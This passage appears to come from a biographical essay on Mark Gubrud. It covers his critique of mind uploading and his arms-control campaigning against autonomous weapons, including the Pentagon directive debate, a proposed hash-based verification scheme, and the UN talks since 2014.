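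That is a good reply to Moravec's reasoning, but it does not show that the patient dies. A reader asked Gubrud why people survive when the proteins in their cells are constantly replaced. He answered that each person is one life and one body, "continuous from birth to death", and that there is no deeper fact about personal identity. A slow enough replacement of neurons might be continuous in that sense too. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) lists gradual replacement and scanning as two ways of leaving biology behind, and Gubrud's argument is much stronger against scanning.

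The sharpest response came within weeks in *Why “Why Transhumanism Won’t Work” Won’t Work*, by the writer Phil Torres (2010), which argued that a pattern can pass from one material to another without anything supernatural. If someone replaces the red dots that form a letter H with blue ones in the same positions, the H is still there. Many philosophers and neuroscientists think the mind likewise depends on how the brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

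Gubrud replied that the dots form an H only for someone who can read, and asked who the reader of a brain would be. This misses the point, because the dots keep the same arrangement whether or not anyone looks at them. Torres's example rebuts the charge that all talk of patterns tacitly assumes a soul.

Gubrud's other, better reply was that a pattern can be copied twice. If you are both copies, then they must be the same person, yet they can think different thoughts and one can die while the other lives. Defenders of uploading can say that you survive only if there is exactly one copy, but then your survival depends on whether another copy exists elsewhere. Gubrud had complained in a 2003 paper that arguments for uploading need "arbitrary rules" of this kind.

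Gubrud and Torres were closer on the central question than their tone suggests. Torres believed an upload would be conscious but would not be the original person, because survival requires physical continuity as well as the right pattern. Gubrud pointed out that they basically agreed.

They disagreed more about transhumanism as a whole. Gubrud called it "uploading writ large" because he thought it treated humanity as an essence that could pass from living people into their technology. Torres answered that transhumanism does not depend on uploading and that Gubrud had misdescribed the movement. Gubrud's criticism fits Kurzweil, who predicted that by 2100 hardly any unmodified human beings would remain, but not someone who wants a cure for ageing and expects to stay human. Gubrud saw the movement turning towards such modest aims, but suspected that its leaders were doing so for public relations.

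None of this made him a sceptic about AI. He evidently wrote an unsigned reply to a reader of the 2010 post, in which he earnestly hoped that AI would be completely different from human intelligence. But he said he would be surprised if, thirty years later, no system could do everything a human can, including "act convincingly like a human".

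## Arms-control research and the campaign against autonomous weapons

By 2010 Gubrud was campaigning against weapons that choose their own targets, which he saw as a step towards the automated war machine described in his 1997 paper. In an April 2015 New Atlantis post, he wrote that he had proposed banning such weapons as early as 1988, and again in 2002 and 2004.

He did most of this campaigning with ICRAC, which Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for international talks on limiting military robots and suggested that the talks consider banning armed autonomous ones. Gubrud wanted a firmer position, and at a workshop in Berlin in October 2010 he presented the first version of what became ICRAC's Berlin Statement. The statement declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on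 the use of force and held that at least one person must be legally accountable for every such decision. A majority of participants voted for it and 21 signed it, including Gubrud, but others disputed the wording or the ethics behind it.

It is unclear when he joined or left ICRAC. He was a member by May 2013, but ICRAC called him a "guest" in *ICRAC opening statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, which he read out in Geneva on April 13, 2015. He is missing from two undated membership lists that ICRAC published, one from Sharkey's time as chair and one from Asaro's.

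### When is a missile autonomous?

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems is First in the World* (2013). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Gubrud found this definition helpful because it avoids arguments about free will. A weapon can meet it even though people wrote its program, and even if someone is watching who could stop it. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), the AI researcher Stuart Russell compares such weapons to chess programs, which people write without choosing the moves.

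Suppose a warship fires a missile at an enemy vessel too far away for the missile's sensors to detect. The missile flies to the area, switches on its sensors, searches, and attacks a ship that matches its stored target description. Nobody intervenes after the launch, so the missile should count as autonomous under the directive's definition. But the directive calls such missiles "semi-autonomous", a category for weapons meant to attack only targets that a human operator has selected. The reasoning is that the operator selects the target by firing at a time and place where the missile will probably find only the intended ship.

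The label determines who has to approve the weapon. Two undersecretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must certify that a new autonomous weapon that uses lethal or physical force meets the directive's requirements, once before the Pentagon can fund it and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this certification. A Pentagon spokesman told Gubrud that the directive, which some readers had taken for a moratorium on killer robots, was "not a moratorium on anything".

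Gubrud described the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons as "fuzzy and broken" in a September 2013 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which ICRAC reposted as *US killer robot policy*. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and decide when to fire. The directive does not specify what the operator must do to select a target, so a spoken "OK" might be enough. Only a trivial change would let such a weapon operate without that approval.

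His main example, in an April 2015 *Bulletin* article, was Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, then due to enter service in 2018. It could steer around threats, search for an enemy fleet, choose one ship and plan its attack without contact with any person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud argued that such a missile has to make a decision as it approaches an unknown ship. Its computer scores how closely the radar and infrared signals match a stored description and attacks if the score is high enough. If its designers required certainty, it would never attack, so there will always be some chance that it mistakes a cruise liner for a warship.

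Paul Scharre, a principal author of the directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz replied that a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only targets that a person has decided to attack. They pointed out that a German torpedo of the Second World War could home in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If that was an autonomous weapon, they said, the debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the debate was about the future.

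The torpedo is an example of why Gubrud's definition isn't enough to decide what to ban, since it covers many weapons that armed forces have used for decades. He accepted this and proposed listing the exceptions, but then people would have to argue about which weapons to exempt. Scharre and Horowitz's definition has a worse problem, because it sets no limit on what the machine may do once a person has named a target. Gubrud observed that even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous under their definition.

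### The case for a ban

In *Stopping killer robots* (2014), another *Bulletin* article, Gubrud argued that human control and responsibility fit naturally into the law of war, and that autonomous weapons threaten peace because they could be so effective. He also asked how people could stay in control of machines that act at superhuman speed.

Gubrud's argument for human control does not depend on robots being inaccurate. Many campaigners said that machines could never meet the requirements in the laws of war to tell civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians. In a 2012 personal essay, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Gubrud conceded that soldiers also make mistakes and that a robot able to recognise armed people might kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on a roof. He wrote that if accuracy were the main concern, the answer would be regulation, not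 a ban.

Gubrud instead proposed a new principle, which he acknowledged he could not derive from existing law. It held that people must decide on every use of violent force and that everyone has a right not to be killed on a machine's decision. He argued that wars have always ended when people, for whatever reason, decided to stop fighting, and that machines built to pursue military goals could not judge when the losses had become too great. Some later campaigners also put dignity first. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* (2019) cites Gubrud's essay and gives dignity priority over the risk to civilians.

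Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, challenged the idea of human control in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He wrote that the pilot of a modern fighter often cannot see the enemy and relies on software to combine and interpret signals from many sensors, and that some warnings would almost always lead the pilot to fire. Ford concluded that the judgment people exercise when they design and deploy a weapon may matter more than their control over it at any given moment.

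This is a serious problem for Gubrud, who had said in a 2013 paper with Altmann that commanders must be able to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, that would rule out attacks on targets a commander knows about only through processed sensor data. Ford's other objection, that tests could show whether machines make worse decisions than people, has less force against Gubrud, who would object even to an accurate machine. But anyone who does not share his moral principle can still prefer strict technical standards, as *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* does.

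His concern about speed is easier to defend without a new moral principle. Payne (2014) reprinted a passage in which Gubrud quotes Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors who opposed a ban but expected the human role to shift "from full command, to partial command, to oversight" as machines improved. The Navy scientist John Canning had suggested letting commanders choose how much autonomy to give a robot in each situation. Gubrud predicted that commanders in desperate combat would choose the maximum.

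He worried most about two such forces facing each other. Rival teams would have designed them in secret, so nobody could test how they would interact. In a crisis, one side's machines might react to a movement or a false alarm, and the other side's machines might react to that, before anyone could step in. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* why armed forces would accept this risk. The communications link delays a remotely controlled weapon by seconds, and human thought delays it by perhaps minutes, while an autonomous weapon can respond in a fraction of a second. Against an equal opponent, the slower side could lose its weapons before it fires them.

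Ford pointed out that warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades without much alarm. Gubrud had already agreed to exempt these guns, provided they protect places or vehicles with people in them and a person supervises them. They are also unlikely to start a war with each other, since they have nothing to shoot at until someone fires a missile. Ford's other examples, a tank battle in an empty desert and a duel between underwater vehicles, answer the worry about civilians but not the one about escalation. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* reports that a 2025 RAND study concluded that AI might on balance make international relations more stable. That conclusion is about AI in general and could be right even if autonomous weapons made a particular crisis more dangerous.

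Gubrud's argument about an arms race starts from the premise that if autonomous weapons work well, no major power will want to be without them. He noted that Russia set up a military robotics laboratory in 2013, a year after the US Navy opened a laboratory for autonomous systems. He thought the United States should use its narrow lead to seek an agreement, while making clear that it would build the weapons if it had to. He also thought the public was on his side. In a 2013 poll, Americans who opposed autonomous weapons outnumbered supporters by two to one, and people close to the military were the most likely to be strongly opposed.

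The same military value makes a ban hard to achieve. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues wish nobody had developed killer robots, but they think it is too late to win support for a ban, because the weapons countries agree to ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. Russell's counterexample is biological weapons. American scientists warned in the 1960s that these could become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he came to believe they would make the United States less secure. The comparison fits swarms of small, cheap drones that kill people better than it fits an anti-ship missile, which only a few countries can build and which gives them a real advantage.

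Ford also argued that a ban would restrain law-abiding democracies and leave Russia and China free to cheat. Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons despite belonging to a treaty with its own inspectors. His argument is strongest against a ban that nobody can verify, and Gubrud and Altmann tried to find a way to verify one.

### How to check a ban

The same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, depending only on its software. Governments would not let foreign inspectors read that software, and could replace it after the inspectors left. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards for evidence that a person had ordered it.

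When an operator ordered an attack, the control console would save what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The government would keep this record. The console would also compute a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered any bit of the record but couldn't be used to reconstruct it. A sealed device called a "glass box", whose design is public, would store the hash and the time of the command.

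A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired, and the first box would send it the hash and time straight after the attack. Inspectors from an international organisation would regularly collect these codes from both boxes. If they became suspicious about an attack, they would ask the government for the full record and make two checks:

hash(record handed over) = hash stored at the time

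time of command < time of firing

If the console logged a command at 12:00:03 and the missile launched at 12:00:02, that command cannot have caused the launch. If someone edited the video a week later, the hashes would not match. Until the government handed over a record, the inspectors would hold only hashes, which are meaningless strings of characters, so a leak would reveal no military secrets.

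Ford did not discuss this scheme, but he dismissed one in which governments would submit their source code to an international authority. One of his objections, that a government could have another computer make the final decision and send it to the weapon, applies to both. The hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was true to begin with. An operator who presses a button whenever the computer prompts them would leave a perfect record. Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Their cameras and personal keys would make cheating harder but not impossible.

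A government might also use weapons it had never declared. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) expected intelligence agencies to notice any programme large enough to matter, since such weapons need extensive testing. Altmann later suggested warning signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

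Armed forces may object most to the scheme's need for a working communications link. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they can keep operating when they lose the signal to their user. Under Gubrud and Altmann's rules, a weapon that had lost contact could not choose a target, so an enemy could protect itself by jamming the link. Altmann considers the cost of the equipment negligible and a lack of political will the main obstacle. A 2014 presentation to the UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters included Gubrud's diagram of the scheme, but ten years later Altmann wrote that it still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

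### Space weapons and hypersonic missiles

Gubrud's work on space weapons continued his 1997 argument that forces in orbit would give an advantage to whichever side struck first. Robotic space weapons were half of his research subject at Princeton, and the Berlin Statement called for a ban on developing, deploying and using them. ICRAC's founders had already listed such a ban in 2009, so including it in the group's programme was not originally his idea.

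He also wanted to stop countries from testing hypersonic missiles, which fly long distances at five or more times the speed of sound without following the high arc of a ballistic missile. In an account quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he said the American case for them was that they could deliver a conventional warhead quickly, for example to kill a terrorist leader. In *Just say no* (2015), his first contribution to a *Bulletin* debate, he wrote that they would more probably be used in the opening salvos of a nuclear war. Nobody had a working long-range model yet, though the United States and China were testing, so a test ban could have stopped the weapon before it existed. The Chinese analyst Tong Zhao agreed that the missiles were destabilising but thought political and technical obstacles made a test ban unlikely (*Banning Hypersonics*, 2015), and no ban followed.

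### The talks since 2014

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a UN convention that restricts weapons causing excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty that most want. By 2024 the talks had produced only voluntary guidelines from 2019. *Lethal Algorithms* (2025) counts 129 countries in favour of negotiating binding rules, 12 against and 54 undeclared. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a treaty by 2026, but there is still none. The Red Cross's proposals, like Gubrud's from 2015, combine bans, such as one on targeting people, with human control over the remaining weapons.

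Directive 3000.09 is still the Pentagon's framework for autonomous weapons. The Biden administration rewrote it, and Horowitz, Gubrud's opponent in 2015, oversaw the office responsible, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The original directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining them, and Ford objected to the campaigners' stricter phrase, "meaningful human control". China's position was unclear even at the start of the talks. In 2014 it criticised an American proposal to focus on legal reviews of new weapons, which Gubrud took as a possible sign of interest in arms control.

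The United States and China are still investing seriously in drones and missiles that can find, follow and destroy targets, according to Albergotti's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* (2025). Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* reports that the US military announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026.

Gubrud's last post on ICRAC's website is the Geneva statement of April 2015, though the group was still addressing UN meetings in 2025, with Asaro as its speaker. His second article in the hypersonic debate came out on July 6, 2015. In an interview in Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots*, probably from spring 2016, he said the right question was where countries must, and can, draw a line to stop the arms race, not how to define autonomy. In June 2016 *IEEE Spectrum* published his article *Why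 Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons? To Survive*.
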